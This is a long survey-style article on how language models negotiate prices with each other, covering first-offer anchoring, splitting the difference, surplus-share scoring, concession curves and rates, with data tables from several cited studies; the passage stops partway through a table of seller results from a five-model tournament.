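# Anchoring, splitting the difference and concession pacing in multi-round negotiation between language models

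## How a multi-round negotiation between models is set up and scored

Negotiation is a back-and-forth search for an agreement that both parties prefer to walking away. In recent years researchers have had large language models negotiate with one another over several rounds, most often about a single price. They do this partly because businesses and individuals are starting to have software agents negotiate for them, and partly because the outcome is a number, which is easy to measure even when the conversation runs to pages.

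Human bargaining tends to follow several named patterns. In first-offer anchoring, the opening offer pulls the final price towards itself more than the information in it justifies. Negotiators also split the difference, so many deals land halfway between two positions. A party's successive offers, plotted against time, form a concession curve. The familiar shapes are the conceder, where the party gives most ground early, and the boulware, where it holds firm until late. In the deadline effect, concessions and agreements cluster just before time runs out.

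Experiments on whether language models do the same share a basic structure, and small design choices can produce or hide a pattern.

### One game, step by step

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, introduced NegotiationArena, an open-source platform on which two models play bargaining games. In its simple seller-and-buyer game, each model receives a prompt with its role, the rules and one private number. The seller's number is the cost of producing an object, 40 units of an invented currency, and the buyer's is the most the object is worth to it, 60 units. Neither model sees the other's number. The seller starts by naming a price, usually with some accompanying text. A program passes the message to the buyer, who accepts or proposes another price. The models continue taking turns until one accepts. If neither has accepted after ten rounds, there is no sale.

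Each party's private number is its limit, or reservation price, which is the worst price it may accept. The prices between the two limits, from 40 to 60, make up the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA), where both sides gain by trading.

Suppose the seller opens at 58 and the buyer answers 42. The seller comes down to 50 and the buyer accepts. The seller ends up 10 above cost and the buyer pays 10 less than the object is worth to it, so the two have divided a surplus of 20 evenly. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, give the general rule. With *s* for the seller's limit, *b* for the buyer's and *p* for the agreed price:

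seller's surplus share = (*p* − *s*) / (*b* − *s*)

buyer's surplus share = (*b* − *p*) / (*b* − *s*)

The shares add up to one. In the example each is 10/20, while a sale at the opening price of 58 would have given the seller 18/20, or 90%. Dividing by the width of the zone lets a researcher compare a game with a 20-unit gap to a game about a house. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) reran NegotiationArena with newer models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They kept the limits of 40 and 60 for one set of games. In another set, they drew new limits for every game and normalised the prices before comparing them.

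A party's concession rate is the distance it moves in one round divided by the distance between its current offer and its own limit. In the same example, the seller has a limit of 40 and moves from 58 to 50, giving up 8 of the 18 units available, or 44%.

In this example, 50 is the midpoint between the two limits and also happens to be the midpoint between the two opening offers. The parties can see each other's offers but not each other's limits, so a model that splits the difference in the everyday sense works from the offers. Had the buyer answered 46 instead of 42, the midpoint of the offers would have been 52, and settling there would have given the seller 60% of the surplus. A claim that models settle at the midpoint is therefore unclear unless it specifies which two positions the midpoint lies between.

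In the example so far, a party that walks away gets nothing. A party's outside option is what it gets without a deal, which negotiation courses call the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark adapted from MBA negotiation exercises, measures each side's gain relative to its outside option. This option can change the score considerably. If a second buyer would pay 45, the seller would have no reason to sell for less. Its effective limit would rise to 45 and the zone would shrink to 15 units, so the same sale at 50 would give the seller 5 of the 15, a third of the surplus instead of half. Bergemann and colleagues avoid this complication by setting the payoff from no deal at zero for both sides.

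When the seller's limit is above the buyer's, every price leaves at least one of them worse off, so the right choice is to walk away. Bergemann and colleagues build 200 of their 600 benchmark cases this way to test whether models recognize this. A model can also agree to a price beyond its own limit, because little besides the prompt prevents it in their simulator. They count such deals as violations and exclude them from the surplus share.

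Surplus share covers only the games that end in a deal, so a high share should be reported with the deal rate. A seller that never goes below 58 would show a share of 90%, but if it lost half its sales by holding out, its average over all games would be 45%, which is worse than that of a seller that closes at 50 every time.

### Which prices count as offers

To measure a concession, a researcher has to know what the offers were, which is hard to tell from ordinary language. Bergemann and colleagues call this the measurement problem. A price in free text may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a reference to the market. For example, a seller who writes that similar items go for 55, and that 52 might be imaginable for payment today, may not have offered either price. Unless researchers know which prices are offers, they can't compute a concession rate or be certain whether the parties agreed.

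Offers can be hard to identify even when people negotiate with each other. For *Language of Bargaining*, Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues (2023) recorded people haggling aloud over a house and hired two trained assistants to label what each speaker was doing. The labels separated new offers from repeated offers and from comparisons. One buyer mentioned a smaller place nearby at $213,000, which is a comparison, but a program that searches for numbers could easily mistake it for a bid. On the 24 transcripts that both assistants labelled, their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. That is respectable for this kind of judgement, but it means that careful human readers sometimes disagree about what a speaker has just done.

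Negotiation setups usually make each model submit its offers separately from its messages. In NegotiationArena, each response has labelled fields, including one for private reasoning that the other side never sees, one for the message and one for the proposed trade. The bilateral-trade simulator of Bergemann and colleagues goes further by giving models separate functions for making an offer, accepting or rejecting one, sending a message and quitting. Only a price submitted through the offer function is binding. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scheme in AgoraBench, a benchmark of nine market settings such as a monopoly or a seller with a bad reputation. Each turn consists of thoughts, talk and one action (buy, sell, reject, deal or quit).

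This settles what is binding, but talk can still influence the other side. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) includes a transcript in which a buyer has bid $25. The seller's formal action is a rejection with no price, but in its talk the seller suggests meeting at $35. In its private reasoning, the buyer treats $35 as the seller's new offer, and it counters with $30. A log of formal actions would show only a bid of $25, a refusal and a bid of $30, as if the buyer had raised its bid unprompted. Studying anchoring in structured games therefore still requires reading the talk.

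The format also changes the bargaining, at least among people. Heddaya and colleagues had participants negotiate once by voice and once by typing only numbers. The average price was about $230,000 either way. But pairs who could only type numbers made about 18 new offers per negotiation, compared with 6 for pairs who talked. They also reached agreement less often (90% of cases against 97%), and their prices were more than three times as widely spread. A concession curve from a numbers-only game is therefore not interchangeable with one from free conversation.

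In PieArena, the parties exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds and then submit the final terms in a structured form. The form is enough to work out who got what, but the earlier offers appear only in the messages.

### The choice of opponent

In self-play, the same model plays both sides. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, ran 100 self-play negotiations for each of four OpenAI models. This simple design guarantees that neither side is the stronger model, but it can hide differences in how models bargain, because both sides bargain the same way. A model that opens timidly might ask for 52 as the seller, bid 48 as the buyer and close at 50. The surplus shares would be the same as in the game that opened at 58 and 42.

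Pairing different models in a round robin helps because every model faces the same set of opponents. Bergemann and colleagues ran one with five models, in which each model buys from and sells to every model, including itself, for 15,000 negotiations in all. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* that an opponent that is itself a language model is a black box, and that the result mixes up what the tested model did with what its opponent happened to do.

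In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues replace the opponent with a scripted program whose hidden limit, urgency and stance the evaluator knows. When the script makes a counter-offer, it moves some fraction of the way to its own limit, and further if it is urgent, with a little random noise. A language model then puts the move into words but cannot change it. Each tested model meets the same opponents in the same situations, so differences in the results come from the tested models. They average surplus over all games where a deal was possible and count a lost deal as zero, so the seller that never goes below 58 scores lower for each possible deal it loses.

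This control has drawbacks. The designers choose how the script concedes, so a closing price partly reflects their choice. The rules also forbid retracting a concession, which Oh and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini tends to do in AgoraBench.

Who speaks first also matters. In Bergemann and colleagues' simulator, the seller always posts the opening price, which they note may favour the seller through anchoring. Zhang and colleagues balance the opening move between the two sides. The wording of the prompt deserves at least as much scrutiny. Bergemann and colleagues' prompt includes expert advice to open aggressively and make smaller concessions as the negotiation goes on, so a model that does both may only be following instructions. The prompt that Bianchi and colleagues print for their resource-trading game sets out rules and a message format but leaves tactics to the model.

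### Comparing models with people

Statements that models bargain "like people", or unlike them, rest on three kinds of comparison that support rather different conclusions.

The most direct way to compare models with people is to give both the same task. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each person had private values for the chips and was paid cash for gains. The researchers then replayed the games with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro under the same starting conditions and rules, without mixing people and models in the same group. Differences in starting position therefore cannot explain a difference in behaviour. Shah and colleagues attempt a similar comparison using the house sale from Heddaya and colleagues' experiment, where the seller's limit is $225,000 and the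 buyer's is $235,000, and they take the human results from that earlier dataset. This match is looser because, in the conversational version, people spoke over an audio call and could earn a bonus that depended on the price, while the models exchanged text.

An easier comparison sets a model result beside published studies of people. Bianchi and colleagues, for example, find a pattern in GPT-4's offers and cite human studies that report a similar one. This can show that an effect runs in the same direction in models and people, but it provides very little evidence about relative size, because the goods, the stakes and usually the measure differ. It therefore cannot establish whether models are more or less anchored than people.

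The remaining option is to have people bargain against models. Zhu and colleagues had business students negotiate with an agent built on GPT-5, in 89 completed sessions about the price of a property and 55 about a job offer. This is the right design for finding out which side gets more when people and models negotiate with each other. It is a poor guide to how people bargain with people or models with models, because each side reacts to the other, and a student may well open differently against a machine than against a classmate. In the property exercise, the students always sold and the agent always bought, so any difference between their results could also come from those roles.

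## Opening offers and how far they fix the final price

In three experiments with people, Galinsky and Mussweiler (*First Offers as Anchors*, 2001) found that whichever side made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better deal, and that higher first offers strongly predicted higher final prices. The opener's advantage disappeared when the other side concentrated on its own target price, the opener's limit or the opener's outside option. Orr and Guthrie (*Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, 2005) pooled the experimental literature in a meta-analysis and put the correlation between opening offer and final outcome at about 0.5.

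Neither claim amounts to anchoring in the strict sense, because an opening offer also carries information. A seller that asks a high price may have high costs, so a buyer that raises its bid in response may be responding sensibly. Most of the evidence on language models is correlational, so it doesn't separate the anchoring effect of an opening offer from the effect of the information in it.

### Strong correlations in self-play

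Bianchi and colleagues ran the first widely cited test, with GPT-4 playing both seller and buyer in 100 games. For each game, a program drew the seller's cost between 20 and 40 and the buyer's limit between 60 and 80. They ranked the games by opening price and by final price, found a rank correlation of 0.716 between the two, and concluded that the opening price was a strong anchor.

However, the side that opened did not do especially well. In a separate tournament, the seller always opened and had a minimum price of 40, while the buyer had a maximum of 60. Most pairings of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Claude 2 models closed below 50, which gave the seller less than half the surplus. GPT-4 paid only 41 on average as a buyer. In these games, the first of the two human findings seems to hold without the second.

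Their ultimatum game, in which the first player proposes how to split $100 and the two then haggle, had the opposite result. The first player almost always came out ahead, unless it was GPT-3.5. Claude models opened by offering about $10 less than GPT models did, and Claude 2.1 kept more than $60 on average against every opponent. But the first player also starts with all the money, so the result can't be attributed to speaking first.

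Ríos and colleagues repeated the 100-game experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the same ranges for the limits. The rank correlation between opening and final price was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. They take this as evidence that models with better reasoning are still susceptible to anchoring.

They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Gemini's correlation between opening offer and final price hardly changed, from 0.90 at temperature zero to 0.92 at temperature one. Claude's rose from 0.71 to 0.90, although more randomness might be expected to weaken the correlation. The higher temperature may have spread the opening offers more widely, which would raise the correlation even if a given change in the opening offer moved the final price by the same amount as before.

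### The part that information plays

In the GPT-4 games, the seller's cost varied between games. A seller with a cost of 38 has reason to open higher than one with a cost of 22, and it will also refuse prices that the other would accept. The opening offer and the final price would therefore rise together even if the buyer ignored the opening offer.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) shows how large this effect can be in supply contracts. Nine models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, bargained over a quantity of goods and a total payment. The seller makes each unit for 30 and the buyer resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. In the main set of 2,160 self-play games, the buyer opened half the games and the seller opened the rest.

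The correlation between opening and final quantity was 0.911 when buyers opened and 0.164 when sellers opened. For payment, the correlations were 0.862 and 0.381. This difference between buyers and sellers would be hard to explain if an opening number drew the outcome toward it simply by being stated.

Liang and Xu connect the high figure to the information about demand in the buyers' openings. Buyers expecting high demand opened at 77.8 units on average, and buyers expecting low demand at 41.6. The opening and final quantities agree because both follow demand. A retailer that expects to sell 80 units wants about 80 in both the first offer and the final contract. Sellers didn't know the demand and opened at 60.5 units on average, close to the midpoint between the two cases, so their openings contained no information about where the quantity should end up.

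A gap this large between two groups of buyers can produce such a correlation by itself. Suppose that in each group the average final quantity equaled the average opening, and that within each group the two varied independently by about 6 units. The correlation over all the games would still be about 0.9. A correlation among buyers with the same demand would be much more informative, because it would hold constant the main thing that an opening reveals.

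The low figure for sellers may also understate their influence, because if most of them opened near 60, their openings varied too little to show a correlation. Buyers and sellers partly share an interest in quantity, since an order that fits demand leaves more profit to divide. The division of that profit is a better test of an opener's advantage, and Liang and Xu find very little advantage there. Buyers captured 54.1% of the surplus when they proposed first and 52.8% when they proposed second. The split depended far more on how much each side stood to lose from delay under the prompts.

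### A correlation built into the measure

Ríos and colleagues converted both the opening and the final price to the seller's surplus share, which is 0 at the seller's limit and 1 at the buyer's, before correlating them. This is a good way to compare one price across games, but it doesn't remove the problem of varying costs from the correlation. Both shares are calculated from the same limits, so any change in the limits moves both at once.

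Suppose that every game opened at 55 and closed at 50, whatever the limits. The opening never varies, so it cannot explain any difference between one game and another. These are the normalised prices at the extremes of the ranges that Ríos and colleagues used:

| Seller's limit | Buyer's limit | Opening of 55, normalised | Close at 50, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
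| 20 | 80 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 80 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

The rank correlation across the four rows is 0.95, with no anchoring at all.

Real prices vary from game to game, which weakens the artefact but doesn't remove it. Suppose instead that the opening price were random between 50 and 60, and the closing price were random between 45 and 55, independently of the opening. With limits drawn from the same ranges, the normalised prices would still correlate at roughly 0.6. The right baseline for the correlations of 0.78 and 0.91 is therefore well above zero, though its exact value depends on how much the unscaled prices varied.

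Ríos and colleagues also found that sellers' opening prices clustered on a few round numbers, especially 50 and other multiples of five, rather than varying smoothly as they would if sellers calculated them from their costs. They call this semantic anchoring, meaning that the model tends to name a familiar-looking number, whatever the object cost. This makes the worry more serious, because openings that stay at 50 while the limits change are very close to the constant opening in the example above, where the correlation comes entirely from the limits.

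Semantic anchoring affects which opening price a model chooses, while first-offer anchoring is the effect of that price on the deal. For example, a model could open at 50 out of habit and the buyer could ignore the number. Ríos and colleagues note that this habit makes a model more predictable and perhaps easier to exploit.

Shared limits can line the points up, but the points in their data also lay close to the diagonal, where the final price equals the opening. Sellers therefore seem often to have received something near their first price. The opening may have anchored the buyer, or the buyer may accept any comfortable price, in which case it would take an opening of 50 straight away because that is already 10 to 30 below its limit. Only games with a different opening could show whether the same buyer would also have paid 58.

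Ríos and colleagues also widened the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits from 10 to 90 in steps and had each model play itself. Sellers got the larger share when the gap was narrow, and buyers did when it was wide. The advantage shifted from seller to buyer at a gap of about 50 for Claude and about 65 for Gemini. Ríos and colleagues attribute the difference to each model's own way of valuing the object. A simpler possible explanation for the shift is that the seller, which cannot see the buyer's limit, opens near a habitual price and raises it too little as the gap widens.

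### Openings that leave no room to bargain

In ordinary haggling, the seller's first price is a ceiling, because buyers rarely offer more than the asking price. A low opening therefore limits what the seller can get, even if the buyer is unbiased.

Models sometimes open so timidly that their first offer, by capping what they can gain, largely determines the outcome. Shah and colleagues had small OpenAI models negotiate the house sale by exchanging offers without any talk. The seller's minimum was $225,000 and the buyer's maximum was $235,000. As sellers, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini revealed their limits early. A seller that asks for only $225,000 gives away the entire surplus unless the buyer volunteers more. GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini did slightly better as sellers, opening between $227,500 and $228,000. As buyers, all four models opened at the seller's minimum.

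People in the same numbers-only task opened near $230,000, the midpoint between the limits, and also settled around there. The models therefore made more extreme opening offers than people when buying and more generous ones when selling.

Even the ceiling set by the seller's first price is not completely firm. Bianchi and colleagues found that a GPT-4 buyer answered that price with a higher one in 11% of games under the usual settings, and in 41% when they raised the buyer's limit to about ten times the seller's cost. This is irrational, since accepting the asking price would be cheaper. Telling the buyer to be self-interested made no significant difference. In those games the buyer seems to have treated a counter-offer as required, even though the seller's offer was already excellent.

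### What happens when someone else sets the opening

A cleaner test assigns the opening at random instead of letting the negotiators choose it. The experimenter could fix the limits at 40 and 60 and have a program randomly set the seller's first price at 48, 52, 56 or 60. The opening is then unrelated to the seller's cost, so a difference in average closing price is an effect of the opening. Pass-through measures this effect as the fraction of a change in the opening that reaches the final price. If raising the opening by 10 raises the close by 4, the pass-through is 40%. If the game always closes at 50 whatever the opening, the pass-through is zero.

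Even if the experimenter randomises the opening price, a buyer who doesn't know this may take a high price as a sign of high cost, so the effect of information would still be mixed with anchoring. The experimenter could separate the two by telling the buyer the seller's actual cost, or that the opening price was drawn at random. Any effect the opening still had on the final price would be anchoring in the strict sense.

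The opening can also affect the seller's later offers. If one seller opens at 60, another opens at 52, and both come down by 2 each round, the first will ask 8 more in every round, even if the buyers' bids are identical. To isolate the buyer's response, an experimenter could script the seller so that its later offers do not depend on its opening. The experimenter would also need to count failed negotiations, since a high opening may drive some buyers away.

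Oh and colleagues come closest to this design in AgoraBench. In its simplest market, they set the seller's opening price for a camera at $550 in one condition and $520 in another. In a third condition, the buyer made the first offer. The average closing prices, with the pass-through calculated from the first two columns, were:

| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens | Pass-through |
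|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 | 18% |

All three buyers paid more after the higher opening. AgoraBench sets the seller's opening above the buyer's limit, so buyers had to bargain to stay within it. The higher prices therefore can't be explained by buyers simply accepting a comfortable first price, as they might be in the games of Ríos and colleagues.

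These figures fall well short of measuring bias. The averages have no measure of spread, and the $5.40 difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash could easily be noise. The buyer may have taken the higher price as a sign of a higher cost, and the seller's concessions started from a higher point. A simple habit of meeting halfway would also produce a pass-through near one half, provided the buyer's bid stayed the same.

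When the buyer opens, Oh and colleagues see a potential first-mover advantage. Two of the three buyers paid less when they opened, but the third, Gemini 1.5 Flash, paid more than in either of the other conditions. A buyer that opens too high can lose by going first, as can a seller that opens too low.

The models here are also old. All three buyers belong to the first generations of Gemini, and the same table appeared in an earlier version of the work, *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025).

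### Instructing the seller to open high

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) let the seller choose its exact opening price. They took 161 products from a dataset of online classified advertisements and gave each side a target price. In the baseline condition, they gave the seller no advice about its opening offer. In the second, they described the anchoring effect in the seller's prompt and instructed it to start above its target. In the third, they also warned the buyer about the tactic in its prompt and suggested countermeasures. GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 each played both sides, with 322 games per condition.

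Neither side had a fixed limit, so these games have no true surplus share. Takenami and colleagues assigned limits afterwards to calculate a score. That score converts into a simpler scale, the distance from the buyer's target (0%) to the seller's target (100%). On this scale, the average prices were:

| Model on both sides | Baseline | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
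| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 | 69% | 97% | 83% |

The instruction raised the price in every row, and each difference between conditions was statistically significant. With GPT-4o on both sides, the seller got almost its full target price on average. However, the averages give a lot of weight to products whose two targets were close together, such as a stool with targets of $13 and $15, where one dollar is half the scale.

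The warning reduced the increase, but most of it remained for three of the four models, and about half for Qwen2.5. The first countermeasure in the warning was to stay focused on the target price. Galinsky and Mussweiler's participants were no longer susceptible to anchoring when they focused on their own targets, but the tasks differ too much to conclude that models are more anchored than people.

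Because the experimenters assigned the tactic to the seller, the higher prices can be attributed to their instruction. It is less clear that the opening number itself raised them. The prompt told the seller to use anchoring to gain an advantage, which might also make it concede less later. Two conversations that Takenami and colleagues present as representative suggest that this can happen. In both, GPT-4o plays buyer and seller negotiating over the same apartment, with a target of $2,550 for the seller and $1,530 for the buyer.

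Without the instruction, the seller asked for $2,550, then $2,300, then $2,150, which the buyer accepted. With it, the seller asked for $2,750, then $2,650, then $2,450, which the buyer also accepted. The buyer bid $1,530 and then about $1,900 both times, so the higher opening did not raise its bids. The final price rose by $300, more than the $200 increase in the opening, because the seller conceded $300 in total instead of $400.

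This is a single pair of conversations, and another run might have gone differently. But it shows why a higher final price is not enough to conclude that the buyer changed its judgement of what the apartment is worth. The buyer's prompt also made acceptance easier by allowing the buyer to exceed its target if the item was really good or came with other perks. Takenami and colleagues added this line to keep negotiations from breaking down. A buyer with a firm limit might have shown a smaller effect or reached fewer deals.

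Takenami and colleagues examined 50 games with GPT-4o in detail. In 32 of them, the buyer reported more satisfaction on a questionnaire when the seller had opened high, even though the buyer paid more. They suggest that a large concession from a high opening looks like a success. People, too, can be satisfied with a negotiation that went badly for them financially. However, these ratings are only what a model writes when asked to rate a conversation, and they changed when the researchers showed the models the finished conversations again and asked for new answers.

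Each agent also had randomly assigned personality traits, such as agreeableness and extraversion. None of these traits correlated significantly with how far the seller's tactic moved the price.

### Whether reasoning protects a buyer

Takenami and colleagues replaced some buyers with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and conclude that such models are less prone to anchoring. The evidence is stronger for one of the two models than for the other.

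Results from the reasoning model QwQ support the claim. When the seller opened high, the price rose by about 28 points on the scale above with Qwen2.5 as the buyer, and by about 18 with QwQ. When the buyer had been warned, the increase was 14 points for Qwen2.5 and zero for QwQ. The comparison is reasonably fair because QwQ was developed from Qwen2.5 and both buyers faced a Qwen2.5 seller.

OpenAI's o1 evidently made better use of a warning than GPT-4o did, but its reasoning gave no protection without one. Without a warning, a high-opening seller raised the price by about 28 points against o1 and about 26 against GPT-4o. With a warning, the increases were 14 and 22 points.

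Although o1 was the better buyer in every condition, a high opening offer from the seller raised its prices about as much as it raised GPT-4o's. In the baseline, o1 paid 55% of the way to the seller's target, compared with 73% for GPT-4o. Against a seller that opened high, these figures rose to 83% and 99%, increases of 28 and 26 percentage points.

The result for QwQ does not necessarily contradict the strong correlations that Ríos and colleagues found in newer models. Takenami and colleagues measure how much the price changes when the seller changes its tactic, whereas Ríos and colleagues measure whether games with higher normalised openings also have higher normalised closes. Part of that relation comes from the shared limits, and their test has no matched model without reasoning. The rise from GPT-4's 0.716 to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.91 also does not show that anchoring has become stronger,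 because Bianchi and colleagues report a correlation between the prices themselves rather than normalised prices.

On this evidence, reasoning can reduce the effect of a high opening in at least one model, and a warning makes the reduction more likely. Ríos and colleagues' results give little reason to doubt this or to extend it to every reasoning model. Liang and Xu tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More effort shortened the negotiations but did not statistically significantly change the division of the surplus. They did not vary the openings in that comparison, so it does not directly test anchoring.

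### Evidence from newer models

In recent work, opening offers are still associated with final prices. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) compares ordinary reasoning with a method called TMI, using a Qwen and a DeepSeek model. With TMI, first bids were lower by 3.74% of the listing price. The price then rose by 1.78 points more than with ordinary reasoning, and the agreed price ended 1.95 points lower. About half of the initial difference therefore remained, similar to the pass-through for two of the older Gemini buyers.

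However, the models chose these bids themselves, and TMI may have changed other parts of their bargaining. The comparison also covers only assignments in which both methods reached agreement in all three attempts, so it leaves out any deals that buyers lost by opening low.

In a second task from the same work, a model asks someone to donate to charity, and the conversation ends at the first valid decision about a donation. An amount suggested in the opening reply could become the final donation because there was no later round in which to raise it. With ordinary reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned an amount below a dollar in that reply, as an easy way to start. When TMI avoided doing so, average donations were 21 cents higher for Qwen and 16 cents higher for DeepSeek. When neither method mentioned a small amount, TMI had no such advantage.

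In Liang and Xu's games between different companies' models, Gemini 3 Pro claimed between 82% and 92% of the surplus in its first offer. Against the leading OpenAI and Qwen models, it ended with 66.7% as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller, better than either rival in the same role. The high opening claim may have helped, but Gemini also reasoned differently from those models about the cost of delay. Even its share as a buyer was far below its opening claim.

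*TERMS-Bench* (2026), in which a script plays the opponent, already has the main feature needed for a stronger test. The script randomly varies how harsh its first offer is, so that the tested model cannot calculate the script's limit from that offer. A researcher could use the same variation to compare closing prices after harsh and mild openings from opponents with the same limit. The difference would be an effect of the opening, but some of it could come from the model inferring the limit, since the first offer is still a rough guide to it. To find out how much is anchoring, the researcher would need to run further games in which the model is told the limit.

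## How fast models concede and what their concession curves look like

Once both sides have named a price, the result depends on how quickly each concedes. Researchers describe this pace either with a curve over the whole negotiation or with a rate for each round. The same offers may look steady on one measure and hurried on the other.

### The standard curve

The usual concession curve predates language models. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, designed programs to bargain over business services. Their working example was British Telecom's procedure for quoting a customer the price of a network, with separate programs acting for departments such as sales, design and legal. Each program built its offers from simple rules called tactics. One tactic might depend on the time left and another on the other side's behavior, and a program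 could change the weight of each during the negotiation.

Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, restate the time-based tactic in a simplified form. For a party that moves from its opening offer to its limit by the deadline, the formula is:

offer in round *t* = opening + (limit − opening) × (*t*/*T*)^(1/*e*)

Here *T* is the last round and *e* sets the shape of the curve. When *e* is above 1 the party is a conceder, and when *e* is below 1 it is boulware. These are the offers of a buyer that opens at 42, has a limit of 60 and must finish in ten rounds:

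| Round | *e* = 2 (conceder) | *e* = 1 (linear) | *e* = 0.5 (boulware) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 45.6 | 42.7 |
| 5 | 54.7 | 51.0 | 46.5 |
| 8 | 58.1 | 56.4 | 53.5 |
| 10 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

The labels depend on how a paper writes the exponent, so the formulas need checking before values from two papers are compared. With *e* in the exponent instead of 1/*e*, a value above 1 means boulware. Nguyen and colleagues use both notations. Their own negotiator follows a curve with 1/*e* in the exponent, but their scripted "hardliner" opponent follows time cubed, which is the same as *e* = 1/3. Halfway through, that opponent has made only 12.5% of its total concession.

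The curve is a rule for building a negotiator, and people and language models may not follow it. It also does not depend on the opponent's offers. The linear buyer in the table offers 51 in round 5 whether the seller has come down to 52 or is still asking 70. A language model generates each price from the conversation so far, so a researcher can only fit a curve to its offers afterwards, as Shah and colleagues did with a hyperbolic tangent for the house sale. Fitting a curve requires several offers from each side, and many games between models end after two or three.

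### Rates for each round

A concession rate can be calculated from just two successive offers and the party's limit. If a seller has a limit of 40, opens at 70 and gives up half the remaining distance to that limit each round, it offers 55, then 47.5, then 43.75. Its rate is 50% throughout, although its steps shrink from 15 to 7.5 to 3.75.

Equal steps give the opposite impression. A seller that comes down from 70 to 40 in ten steps of 3 has a rate of 10% at the first step, 20% at the sixth and 100% at the last. The rate rises only because the distance left to the limit shrinks. A constant rate of 50% is very fast compared with the curves above. After five of ten rounds, the party would have given up 97% of its room, compared with 71% for the conceder with *e* = 2.

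The concession rate can miss how a deal divides the surplus, as an example from Bergemann and colleagues shows. A seller will take no less than $900 for a used laptop, and a buyer will pay no more than $1,200. The seller opens at $1,400 and the buyer bids $950. The seller then comes down to $1,150, giving up $250 of the $500 between its opening price and its limit, a rate of 50%. The buyer goes up to $1,050, giving up $100 of its $250, a rate of 40%. The seller accepts $1,050, and the two split the $300 surplus evenly despite their different rates.

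By accepting, the seller gave up another $100 of the $250 it had left. A concession rate calculated only from offers leaves this out, so a model that accepts a price will look firmer than one that offers the same price.

The example also counts each turn as a round, so its five rounds include only one new offer from each side after the opening offers. A concession rate "per round" in this setting is therefore the size of one of very few moves.

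The number of offers also affects comparisons of concession speed. In Heddaya and colleagues' house sale, people who typed only numbers needed three times as many offers to reach about the same price, so they probably conceded much less with each offer, even if they were no tougher overall.

### Concessions among eBay traders

Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, studied more than 25 million negotiations on eBay's Best Offer system, where buyers and sellers take turns making offers. As Bergemann and colleagues summarise the results, sellers' offers fell and buyers' offers rose as bargaining went on. More patient buyers got lower prices, and experienced traders captured more of the surplus. Traders also bargained differently over cheap and expensive goods, because haggling takes a fixed amount of time and effort, which matters more when the item is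 cheap.

There is some evidence that people on eBay settle too easily, at least if only money matters. In *The Science of the Deal*, Green and Plunkett (2022) trained neural networks on eBay's transaction records to act as buyers. Bergemann and colleagues report that these programs did better than people by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer. A person might reasonably prefer to pay a few dollars more to finish sooner.

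eBay's records contain traders' offers but not their limits, so they can't be used to calculate a concession rate in the sense used here. A buyer who raises an offer from $50 to $55 has given up half of the available room if the buyer's limit is $60, but only a tenth if it is $100. Data of this kind can show that offers converge and how the dollar steps change, but not whether models concede faster or slower than eBay traders relative to their limits.

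Negotiators may shrink their concessions on purpose to suggest that they are close to their limit, as the prompts in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament recommend. But concessions also shrink when a negotiator gives up a constant fraction of the remaining room each time, so shrinking concessions alone don't show an intention to signal.

### Concession rates in a tournament of five models

In a simulator, the researcher sets the limits and can calculate the rates exactly. Bergemann and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3, having all 25 pairings negotiate over the same listings for up to ten rounds. The figures below cover the 400 listings where a deal was possible and are averaged over all five opponents.

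As sellers, the models performed as follows:

| Seller | Opening as a multiple of cost | Concession rate | Surplus share | Deal rate | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.04 | 0.55 | 77.0% | 95.6% | 6.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.06 | 0.43 | 72.6% | 91.7% | 7.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.07 | 0.52 | 57.7% | 95.2% | 6.08 |
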